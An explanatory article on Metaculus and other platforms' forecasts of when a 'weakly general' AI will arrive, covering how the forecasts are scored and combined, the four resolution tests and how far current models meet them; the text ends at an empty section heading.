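# Forecasts of General-Purpose AI by 2026 on Metaculus and Similar Platforms

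## What a forecasting platform asks and how it scores the answers

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect people's probabilities for future events and check them against what happens. Metaculus, one of the best known, has asked since January 2020 when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. This is a modest version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-like ability. To qualify, a single program must pass four set tests: a conversation test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. In early 2023 the median forecast was January 2026, which The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. However, the forecasts varied widely, and the crowd gave about even odds that the system would come later. The four tests also require much less than most people mean by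 "human-like".

The Decoder said the system should be able to do everything a typical college graduate finds easy, but the question lists the four tests and adds that a typical graduate could easily complete them. The article gave the number of forecasters, 747, and the much later dates that the crowd had previously favoured, but no range around the crowd's date of January 2026. It also mentioned a separate, harder question, which adds robotics and a two-hour Turing test (a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which). The crowd's date for that question was October 2031.

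### Date questions and deadline questions

The weakly general AI question is a date question, meaning it asks when something will happen. Each forecaster answers with a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over the possible dates. People usually quote the median, the date with half of the probability before it and half after. The lower quartile has a quarter of the probability before it, and the upper quartile has three quarters.

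In 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general AI question, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, from about 1,800 forecasters. The crowd therefore put a quarter of its probability on dates before late September 2026 and another quarter on dates after the start of November 2029, a spread that a headline omits if it gives only the median. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) allows any date up to the year 2200, and in one earlier snapshot the crowd gave a 2.2% probability to a later date or to never.

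A deadline question asks whether something will happen by a given date, and forecasters answer with a single probability. One example was "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?", which Metaculus settled as No. In its *FAQ*, Metaculus asks question writers to use "before" instead of "by", and defines "before 2030" as ending at midnight Universal Time at the start of 1 January 2030.

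A date question provides more information than a deadline question, since one curve gives a probability for every possible deadline. The practical advantage of a deadline question is that everyone knows when the answer will come, while a date question about AI can stay open for decades.

### Reading a deadline probability off a date forecast

Visitors to Metaculus can view a date forecast as a cumulative probability, which is the chance that the event happens before a given date. Anyone who has only the three quoted dates can approximate this chance by drawing straight lines between them.

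Take the 2026 figures and ask for the probability that the first weakly general system arrives by 31 December 2026. The lower quartile, 23 September 2026, accounts for 25%. The next 25 points lie between that date and the median, a stretch of 345 days, and 99 of those days fall before the end of the year:

$$25\% + \frac{99}{345} \times 25\% \approx 32\%$$

The 32% figure is approximate. From the quartiles alone, we know only that the answer lies between 25% and 50%, and drawing a straight line between them means assuming that probability builds up evenly. The crowd's probability is spread more thinly later on, where the 25 percentage points after the median take 790 days. If it was already thinning in the autumn of 2026, the true figure is somewhat above 32%, and if it was still climbing towards its peak, the true figure is somewhat below.

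The 32% is too high for anyone who knows, late in the year, that no system has yet qualified, because most of it belongs to dates before 23 September. By the same straight line, the crowd had put 30.3% on dates up to 5 December 2026 and 32.2% on dates up to 31 December. For a reader on 5 December who is sure that no system has qualified, that leaves 1.9 of the remaining 69.7 points, or a chance of under 3% that one will by the end of the year.

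Forecasters can reasonably assign some probability to dates that have already passed. Metaculus resolves a date question to the day its conditions were met, but it may decide this later, once the evidence is conclusive. So a question still open in December could in principle resolve to a date in October.

### How one number comes out of a crowd

The dates quoted so far come from the community prediction, which Metaculus makes by combining its users' individual forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, it is a weighted median, which keeps one extreme answer from moving the result much. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. The community prediction is 60%, while a plain average would be 53%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%. On a date question, Metaculus weights each forecaster's whole probability curve and combines the curves into one.

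Metaculus counts only each person's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*-th a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. With 1,800 forecasters, roughly the newest 60 carry half of the total weight, so the headcount shown beside the combined forecast greatly overstates how many people have a real influence on it. Without some such rule, the combined forecast would become outdated, because people forecast once and forget to update. Metaculus also withdraws forgotten forecasts automatically, but by default only after a tenth of a question's lifetime, which is 18 years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2200.

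There is no settled way to discount old forecasts. New ones tend to arrive in bursts after news. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) searched the forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions for moments when their distribution shifted, then gave most weight to forecasts submitted since the latest probable shift. This beat the standard methods they compared it with. A community prediction therefore depends partly on how the forecasts are combined, and two reasonable methods applied to the same forecasts can give different dates.

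Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. It also excludes forecasts by bots unless a viewer chooses to include them.

### From draft to resolution

Any registered user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them for clarity, and Metaculus staff write many questions themselves. Most of the work goes into the resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine a question's outcome. A background section usually appears above the criteria, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

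Metaculus tries not to change a question's terms after forecasting begins, since a change of meaning would penalize people who answered the old wording. It sometimes issues a clarification, preferably early. When the event seems to have happened, staff check it against the question's criteria, using what the platform calls credible sources, such as journalism, academic work or an organization with direct knowledge. They can reverse a decision that turns out to be wrong.

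Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. Since April 2023 it has had a separate outcome, annulment, for cases where the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, for instance because a data source changed its methods in a way the question writer had not foreseen. Metaculus says that writing good questions "only gets harder the farther the question looks into the future". It also warns that a question is biased towards No, whether or not the event occurred, if showing that it did takes a heavy burden of proof or a lot of research. That warning applies to a question about a system that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", because even if a capable system exists, the question can't resolve Yes until someone presents the evidence.

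Metaculus may appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide the answer, for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. This makes an answer more likely, but forecasters must also predict how the council will read the criteria.

### Scores, play money, real money and panels

People on Metaculus forecast for scores and rankings, and in some tournaments for cash prizes, but they don't trade with each other as people do on a prediction market. A trader there buys a share that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.29 works as a forecast of 29%. Someone who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain by buying at that price, and the buying pushes the price up. Manifold runs such markets with play money. Kalshi and Polymarket, which Metaculus contrasts itself with in *Less Noise, More Truth*, use real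 money.

Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued in 2023 that prediction markets differ fundamentally from her platform because traders want profit, while its forecasters want to be right. She added that large enough stakes tempt people to manipulate a result instead of predicting it. Her position gave her an obvious interest in making this argument. The argument for markets is that they react quickly. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets*, one commenter noted that the first trader to act on news in a busy market takes the profit, so prices should adjust within minutes. On the questions compared there, however, Metaculus forecasts tended to update faster, which the same commenter attributed to more people revising their forecasts on Metaculus than on Manifold. On a quiet question, the number of people following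 it may matter more than their incentives.

A bigger problem in comparing platforms is that two questions with the same name may be about different events. The creator of a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, took the idea from Metaculus, where the median at the time was 18 October 2025. But the market would resolve Yes if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, with no mention of Metaculus's four tests. One trader bet on No because of the video game and the requirement for a single unified system, both of which come from the Metaculus criteria. Another refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased. The price was 29% in one snapshot, but it is hard to say exactly which event traders were forecasting.

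For an invited panel, an organiser picks the respondents, who may be AI researchers or people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and asks them all the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus keeps such a group, its Pro Forecasters, for paying clients. They need at least 75 resolved questions and a year of experience to qualify. Unlike an open website, a panel lets readers know who answered. But its answers don't change until somebody runs the survey again, and in AI a year-old answer may predate most of the evidence.

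### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance will happen. Checking calibration requires many events, because the outcome of a single event cannot show whether a forecast of 32% was the right number.

Metaculus reports that the community prediction passes this check, and that events it gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. This claim covers all the platform's questions together. A crowd can be well calibrated across a large pool of questions but poorly calibrated on a small group of them, such as those about AI, because errors in a small group barely affect the overall result.

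Calibration also differs from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which the literature calls discrimination, refinement or sharpness (the terms are not quite identical). If 50 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who says 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest, if 90% of the first group and 10% of the second resolve Yes. Only the second forecaster's answers show which questions are more likely to resolve Yes.

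### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A good score has to reward both qualities. The Brier score, which Brier published in 1950, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Of the two forecasters above, the one who always says 50% scores 0.25 and the other scores 0.09.

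A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the base rate *q*, the share of events that happen. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models succeed, notes that a forecaster who always states *q* will score *q*(1 − *q*). On questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108. That is good if about half of the questions resolved Yes, but if only 12% did, someone could have matched it by forecasting 12% on every question. Some authors also add the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles the score, as *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains in the documentation for the scoringrules software library.

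The logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to Good in 1952, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = \ln P(\text{outcome})$$

The log score is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. A forecast of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. The Brier scores for the same forecast are 0.09 and 0.49.

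Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening but is considering reporting a different probability. The table shows the average score they should expect, given that belief, from each of four possible reports.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.210 | −0.61 |
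| 90% | 0.250 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.294 | −1.39 |

The truth wins in both columns, and a little algebra shows why it always will. If the forecaster believes *b* and reports *p*, the expected Brier score is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no report can remove. The second is a penalty for the distance between report and belief, and it is zero only when *p* equals *b*. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is $b\ln p + (1-b)\ln(1-p)$, and setting its slope to zero again gives *p* = *b*. Both rules are therefore strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their actual belief.

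Many plausible scoring rules don't reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster assigned to the correct answer. Someone predicting whether a fair die will show a six should say 17%, which would earn an average score of 0.72 under that rule, but they could raise their average to 0.80 by exaggerating and saying 5%.

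The two proper scores diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecast of 99% for something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no maximum, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores for this reason, since it is interested in events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. It rescales them so that a forecast of 50% scores zero and a perfect one scores 100. For date questions, it takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct date. A tall, narrow curve therefore scores well if it sits over that date and badly if it doesn't. Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every curve to keep the worst losses finite.

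### What a proper score leaves open

Forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs only if rewards follow the score. Hassoun and colleagues mention the standard exception, a contest in which the prize goes to the overall winner, which gives someone in the middle of the field a reason to give extreme answers and hope for luck. Metaculus divides its tournament prizes among forecasters according to their scores, and considers this close enough to proper when a tournament has many independent questions.

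A proper score also doesn't determine whether people answer or how hard they think. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* relayed a complaint that, under the points system Metaculus used until late 2023, forecasters gained points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible, so the way to collect points was to answer everything.

A subtler scoring problem, which directly affects questions about AI, is that a question with a deadline can resolve early only as Yes. Without a correction, a forecaster could start at 99%, score highly if the event happened right away, and switch to an honest forecast if it didn't. Metaculus gives the example of a worker who has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. This trick earns 68 points on average, while honest forecasting earns 36. Metaculus corrects for this by averaging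 every score over the question's whole scheduled life, counting the time after it resolves as zero. With that rule, honest forecasting earns 56 points and the trick earns 48.

The weakly general AI question is scheduled to run for 180 years. If it resolves in September 2027, the crowd's median date, fewer than eight of those years will count towards forecasters' scores. The rest will enter the average as zeros, so each forecaster will get about 4% of the score that the same forecasts would otherwise have earned. Forecasters still do best by submitting the probabilities they actually believe, but with so few points at stake, they have little reason to work on improving their forecasts.

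## What Metaculus counts as weakly general AI and how much has been met

Forecasters on the weakly general AI question predict when a single system will pass all four tests listed in the question. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, wrote it in January 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3. He pointed to surveys of AI researchers whose answers ran from 2040 to well past 2100, and he hoped the platform's forecasters could narrow that range. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text, which also sets out who decides whether a system has passed.

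An earlier version of the Metaculus question applied these conditions to "an artificial general intelligence", a phrase that is still in its web address. By March 2023 the title had become "weakly general AI" and the definition referred only to an "AI system". The change matters mostly to people who quote the early forecasts, because the first forecasters answered a question with a much more ambitious title.

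### The conversation test

A qualifying system must "reliably" pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring an annual contest in which judges typed messages to hidden people and programs. The most humanlike program usually won a bronze medal. The organisers reserved a silver medal for a program that could pass as a person in text, but none ever won it.

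*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, gives the rules of the 2018 final. Four judges faced four programs and four people over four rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay rates this as the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who notices one weakness can spend the rest of the time pressing on it.

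The best evidence that language models can do this comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which reports two preregistered randomised experiments, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then had to pick the human. If people can't tell the two apart, they should pick the program about half the time.

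When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular humanlike character, participants picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56%, which is not statistically different from the people it competed with. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%.

It is worth working out what these rates would mean under the Loebner rules. If each of four judges independently picks the program with probability *p*, then the chance that at least two of them do so is

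$$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3$$

The table applies this to the published rates and gives the chance of winning three contests in a row, which is one possible meaning of "reliably".

| Program | Rate at which judges pick it | Chance of winning silver | Chance of winning three times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73% | 94% | 82% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 56% | 77% | 46% |
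| A perfect imitation of a person | 50% | 69% | 32% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona prompt | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 23% | 1% |

A program that nobody could tell from a person would still fail to win the medal almost one time in three, by chance. So "reliably" can't sensibly mean winning every time, and Aguirre didn't specify a required win rate.

The bottom row is a reason to distrust the whole calculation. It implies that ELIZA would win silver in more than one contest in five, yet no program won silver in almost three decades of Loebner contests, under rules that varied somewhat. The most likely explanation is that judges in the real contest were much harder to fool than people in a five-minute chat with a stranger. If so, the 73% doesn't apply to that contest either.

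One difference between the two settings is the length of the conversations. By the time the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, it included a replication with 15-minute conversations, and the models could still pass as human at that length, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. This weakens the objection that five minutes is too short, though 15 minutes is still less than 25.

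The judges' skill seems to me the bigger gap, or would to anybody who has watched an expert question a chatbot.

 

Jones and Bergen recruited undergraduates and paid online participants, not specialists, and they discuss expert judges as a separate and possibly harder test. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online group, which UC San Diego suggests was because the students could quiz each other about campus life. Experts have stronger methods than this, such as asking for something rude or forbidden that a person might well type but that commercial chatbots are trained to refuse.

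The Loebner essay predicted that an unmodified model would fail by being too capable, for instance by knowing the exact population of Norway, and guessed that fine-tuning or even a prompt might fix this. The drop from 73% to 36% without a persona prompt supports this. Bergen attributes the models' wins to their humanlike mistakes, and he now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The criteria allow a persona prompt, but a system that needs one to pass is showing skill at acting more than general ability.

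Forecasters distinguish between easier and harder versions of the Turing test. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for passing a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, while the median for the weakly general AI question, which requires passing the silver Turing test and three other tests, was October 2027. Different people answered the two questions, but the order makes sense only if most of them expect the silver test to be easier.

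### The question about the silver test

Metaculus also asked about this test in a separate question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* The combined forecast from 791 forecasters was 60%, with the middle half of their answers between 40% and 75%. In December 2024 the question was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution. It is unclear how Metaculus later resolved it.

The title could cause a dispute because "by 2026" can mean either the start or the end of that year. Metaculus now tries to avoid this ambiguity by asking writers to use "before". A larger difficulty is that nobody can enter the contest any more, because the organisers discontinued it after running it once more in 2019 without the usual judges.

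That problem affected a smaller Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Its five forecasters had a median forecast of July 2031, but Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous about a month after it opened in September 2021. The weakly general AI question avoids this problem because it requires only a test of the silver *type*, so somebody could stage an equivalent with four sceptical judges and 25 minutes a round. That would cost very little compared with training a model. The published experiments are shorter and use lay judges, so on a strict reading the conversation test is still unmet.

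### Common sense and the Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by knowing how the world works. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test. A program could not pass Levesque's test by joking or changing the subject.

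Aguirre set the pass mark at 90% on a "robust version" of this challenge, such as WinoGrande or any comparable dataset on which people score above 90%. A robust version was needed because Levesque's original collection had only a few hundred problems, and by 2019 specially trained language models were already getting 90% of them right. Researchers suspected that the models were exploiting word associations, such as a link between "permit" and "refuse", without working out what the sentence meant.

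Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built *WinoGrande* to remove that shortcut. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences and collected about 44,000 problems. A filtering algorithm then trained many simple classifiers on the sentences and removed problems whose answers the classifiers could predict too easily. People scored 94% on the remaining problems. The best model at the time scored 79% when trained on the full set of training examples.

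Neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 reached the 90% pass mark for the Winograd test on WinoGrande, the one dataset that the criteria name. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives a best score of about 78% on WinoGrande and just under 90% on the older, easier collection. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, nevertheless credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test when he counted three of the four tests as met in February 2026, as Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported. Today's models are much stronger and would very probably pass, but developers mostly no longer report the score.

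WinoGrande has weaknesses as a measure of common sense. Each problem has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. People agree with the answer key 94% of the time, only four points above the pass mark. Some of the remaining errors probably come from faulty questions. The problems have also been on the internet since 2019, so models may have seen them in training.

A subtler weakness is in the scoring. *Back to Square One* (Elazar et al., 2021) argued that a model should get credit only if it answers both sentences of a pair correctly, because someone who understands the trophy sentence should also understand its twin. If a model gets 90% of single sentences right and its errors fall at random, it gets both sentences of a pair right only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, while the score for random guessing drops from 50% to 25%.

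The clause doesn't require this stricter scoring. Aguirre required a system to pass the Turing test "reliably", but for the Winograd test he asked only for a score of 90% or more, and ordinary scoring takes one answer per question. The Winograd test is therefore the one a current model is most likely to pass without dispute, once somebody publishes its score.

### School mathematics from page images

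The mathematics test uses the SAT, the exam that many American students take for university admission. A system must take the full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020 and do as well as the 75th percentile of that year's students, which was 600 points out of 800 in 2016. It must work only from images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. It may train on other mathematics problems if they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams.

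In January 2020 these restrictions made the task harder. Because the pages were given as images, a program had to read diagrams and printed formulas as well as solve the problems. The limit on exams meant it had to apply what it had learned elsewhere, since it couldn't learn from a large set of old papers.

GPT-4 reached the required score in 2023. OpenAI reported 700 points, which it placed at about the 89th percentile, and Mollick therefore counts the test as met. However, OpenAI gave the model images only for the questions that needed them and presented the rest as text. Current models read whole pages without trouble, and their mathematics is far beyond this level. As of October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when a publicly available language model would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was July 2026.

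Metaculus also requires a system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. This limit was in the question's text in March 2023 and was still there in 2026. Almost any large model has probably exceeded it, because developers train on huge collections of text from the web, where the College Board, which runs the SAT, has posted complete practice exams, and where students and tutors discuss old questions. Developers rarely publish what is in their training data, so outsiders can't check.

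Normally a tester could get around this by using an exam that the model can't have seen. That would measure the model's ability, but it wouldn't satisfy the wording, which also restricts what else is in the training data. Such an exam would also be hard to get, because the SAT has since moved to a digital format and nobody will write a new paper exam of the 2015–2020 kind for real students.

A strict reader could therefore keep the question open because of a school exam on which every leading model would score very highly. The limit was meant to rule out memorisation, and a model that solves much harder, unpublished problems clearly doesn't do so by memorising old SAT papers. Whoever settles the question will probably be tempted to treat this condition as met, though the text doesn't explicitly allow it.

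### Montezuma's Revenge

The last test is a 1984 Atari video game in which the player guides an explorer through a pyramid, past skulls, snakes and disappearing floors. A qualifying system must learn the game from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

Montezuma's Revenge was famous among AI researchers because programs that learn by trial and error failed at it. Such a program presses buttons and repeats whatever raised the score. In the opening room, the explorer earns no points until he reaches a key, which requires climbing down ladders, crossing a gap and jumping over a rolling skull. Random button-pressing almost never gets that far, so the program has nothing to learn from. An agent that DeepMind published in 2015 played many other Atari games at about human level but scored zero on this one.

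OpenAI researchers made the breakthrough in 2018 with a method called random network distillation, which rewards a program for reaching screens it finds unfamiliar. Their agent sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level. It needed an enormous amount of practice, though. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so the limit of 100 hours comes to

$$100 \times 3{,}600 \times 60 = 21.6 \text{ million frames}$$

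The agent's standard training runs took about two billion frames, or more than 9,000 hours. So when Aguirre wrote the clause, an agent could already find the rooms. The difficulty was doing it with roughly a ninetieth of the practice, which is closer to how a person learns.

Language models learn from their training data what keys and ladders are for, and many were surely trained on descriptions of this game, but they respond slowly. In the GPT-4 period, the software researcher Andy Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially tuned version of the model could pass the other three tests, but he did not see how to make it play the game in real time.

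Early attempts with agents that control a computer also ran into perception problems. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes trials of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that looks at a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, and reports that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The weakly general AI question prompted the trials. According to the essay, the question seemed resolved "in spirit" years earlier, and this one game was keeping it open.

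In September 2026 Joey Krug had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, play Montezuma's Revenge. He paused the game while the model computed its moves. Krug doubted that the run met the detailed criteria of the Metaculus question, and the pausing is one obvious reason for doubt.

Other people have used the same method. A player called CozyBlaze had Astra finish the puzzle game Portal, and Notebookcheck described how the game froze whenever the model needed to think, then continued while it carried out its next moves. The run took about 24 hours and 3,300 tool calls, or about one call every 26 seconds. At that pace, if Montezuma's Revenge ran without pauses, the skull would reach the explorer long before the model's next move.

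On balance, the wording of the criteria suggests that pausing is allowed. They limit the system to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests an amount of game experience converted into hours, and Aguirre could easily have required play in real time instead. Researchers counted older agents' experience in this way too. Their simulated console waited for the program to choose its next move, and nobody regarded this as cheating. The argument against pausing is that a person at an Atari has to react in time, and the console had no pause button. Quick reactions may therefore be part of playing with standard controls.

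A successful run would have to meet other conditions besides the one on pausing. The system must work from the picture alone, so a harness that reads the explorer's position from the console's memory would disqualify it. It must also visit all 24 rooms, so finishing the level by the shortest route would not be enough. A referee would also want to know how many hours of play went into earlier failed attempts, since the system may have kept notes from them.

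The requirement that a system "learn" the game is harder to judge, because a model that has read a walkthrough could follow it without discovering anything. The criteria limit the number of SAT exams in the training data but not the number of guides to Montezuma's Revenge, presumably because in 2020 a game-playing program couldn't read them. Evidence from unfamiliar games suggests that Astra doesn't depend on walkthroughs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the model with members of the public on game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Using a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. Because ARC Prize counted actions rather than seconds, the result shows that Astra learns efficiently but not whether it can react quickly.

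### One system for all four tests

The criteria require a "single unified software system" to pass all four tests. The system should also be able to talk a person through its answer to an SAT question, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game. Aguirre added that he meant this to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind a common front end, not to be an extra test of introspection.

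That sentence set the hardest requirement on the page in 2020. The essay on Operator cites GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, as signs that the question was already resolved in spirit. But GPT-3 could not process images, Agent57 could not generate text, and a program that switched between them would have been the kind of bundle Aguirre ruled out.

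Modern models have made this condition much easier to meet, because one model now reads images, writes text and operates software. But there is still no evidence that any one model passes all the tests. Mollick's tally relies on GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT, and the video game run used GPT-6 Astra. It's reasonable to expect a newer model to keep its predecessors' abilities in mathematics and common sense. The Turing test would have to be run again, though, because training a model to be an expert assistant may also make it worse at passing for an ordinary person.

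The criteria also don't specify where a system ends, and they predate the practice of building agents by putting a model in a harness of software and prompts. A model that plays a video game needs software to capture the screen, press the buttons and store notes, and a model in a Turing test needs a persona prompt and perhaps a delay so that it doesn't type too fast. If the same model makes the decisions each time, most people would probably call it one system. The case is weaker if the game harness includes a separate program that plans routes or recognises objects.

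A more basic criticism of the question is that every test except the conversation is a narrow task, so a program could pass them without being good at anything else. Defenders reply that a single system able to pass all four tests would have to be general enough to do many other things. This reply is convincing for a model built for general use, but less so for one trained specifically to pass the tests. Apart from the limit on SAT exams, nothing in the question's text forbids such training.

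### Who decides, and what date counts

The question can be settled by someone demonstrating a system that passes, or by developers making a "confident credible statement" that their existing system can pass. If people dispute the result, Aguirre and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. The harder general AI question is slightly different. In its copy on the play-money market site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, such a panel can also settle the question by vote when nobody has raised a dispute.

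A statement by the developer is by far the easiest route, and it would also settle whether a model meets the limit on SAT exams, since only the developer knows what went into the training data. But the statement has to address these specific criteria. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's release that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but that isn't a claim about the Loebner Prize and an Atari game. Companies have little commercial reason to make such a claim, and the question could stay open for a long time because no one with a suitable model runs the tests.

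Metaculus listed the question without a resolution in the second half of 2026, while settled questions on the same page showed theirs, so the question appears to be still open in December 2026. The evidence on the individual tests is consistent with this. A current model would very likely pass the Winograd schemas, and would pass the SAT unless the panel enforces the limit on training data. Results on the conversation test and the video game are impressive but do not meet the written conditions.

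The question resolves to the first day on which somebody publicly describes the system "and its capabilities" in a talk, press release, paper or other report, even if that day has already passed. If the panel decided in spring 2027 that GPT-6 Astra meets all the criteria, the question could resolve to 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released it. That is exactly a year before the crowd's median and about three weeks before its lower quartile.

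Even then the date could be disputed. Suppose OpenAI described Astra's mathematics and conversation in September 2026, but nobody showed that it could explore all 24 rooms until February 2027. The question would resolve to September if a general description of the model is enough, but to February if the public must have been told about each of the four capabilities. A forecaster with a narrow curve could score very well under one reading and badly under the other, so such a dispute also makes the result less useful for checking calibration.

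The rule also changes how to read the chance of under 3% that a system would qualify in the last weeks of 2026. That figure assumes the reader is sure on 5 December that no system has qualified yet. Few readers can be sure of that, because Astra is already public and so much depends on how three people would interpret "reliably", "learn" and "equivalent". A forecaster in December 2026 should keep some probability that a system qualified in the preceding months. How much depends mainly on whether they expect anyone to run the missing tests on a model that already exists.

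## Other ways to define the milestone

A forecaster who finds the four tests of the weakly general AI question too easy or too odd can choose from many other definitions. A good definition should track general capability, so that a system that meets it can also do many things nobody tested. It should also be clear enough that two honest judges with the same evidence would give the same answer. These aims conflict because general capability is broad and judges can check only a limited number of specific things.

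### A harder bundle of tests

Metaculus opened its general AI question in August 2020, seven months after the weakly general one. This question also requires a single system to pass four tests, but the tests are much harder. In the text that Manifold reproduces, the system must "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which people can exchange pictures and audio as well as text. In an adversarial test, the judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions that favour the human participants. The system must also be able to control a robot that follows written instructions to assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model", or an equivalent.

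The other two tests use datasets. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, the system must average 90% across all subjects and score at least 75% in each. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each.

Two judges would rarely disagree about the dataset scores. The 75% floor is sensible, since an average alone would let a system make up for a poor score in law with an excellent one in chemistry. But the floor also makes the result depend on the lowest-scoring subject, so even a perfect expert would fail if the answer key for one subject contained enough mistakes.

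The Turing test and robot assembly requirements leave more to judgement. The system has to pass the Turing test "reliably", yet one demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. The criteria also don't explain what counts as equivalent to a model Ferrari. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether a robot qualifies if it builds a simpler kit, or the same kit with a few pieces already in place.

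Requiring robotics also changes what the date means, because an AI that could do every desk job would still fail if robot hands were too clumsy to fit small parts. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 4 April 2030, from 1,499 forecasters, with quartiles in October 2026 and April 2038. The middle half of the probability covered eleven and a half years, compared with about three for the weakly general AI question in 2026. Some of the extra width is probably there because forecasters have to predict progress in robotics as well as AI.

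### One long conversation

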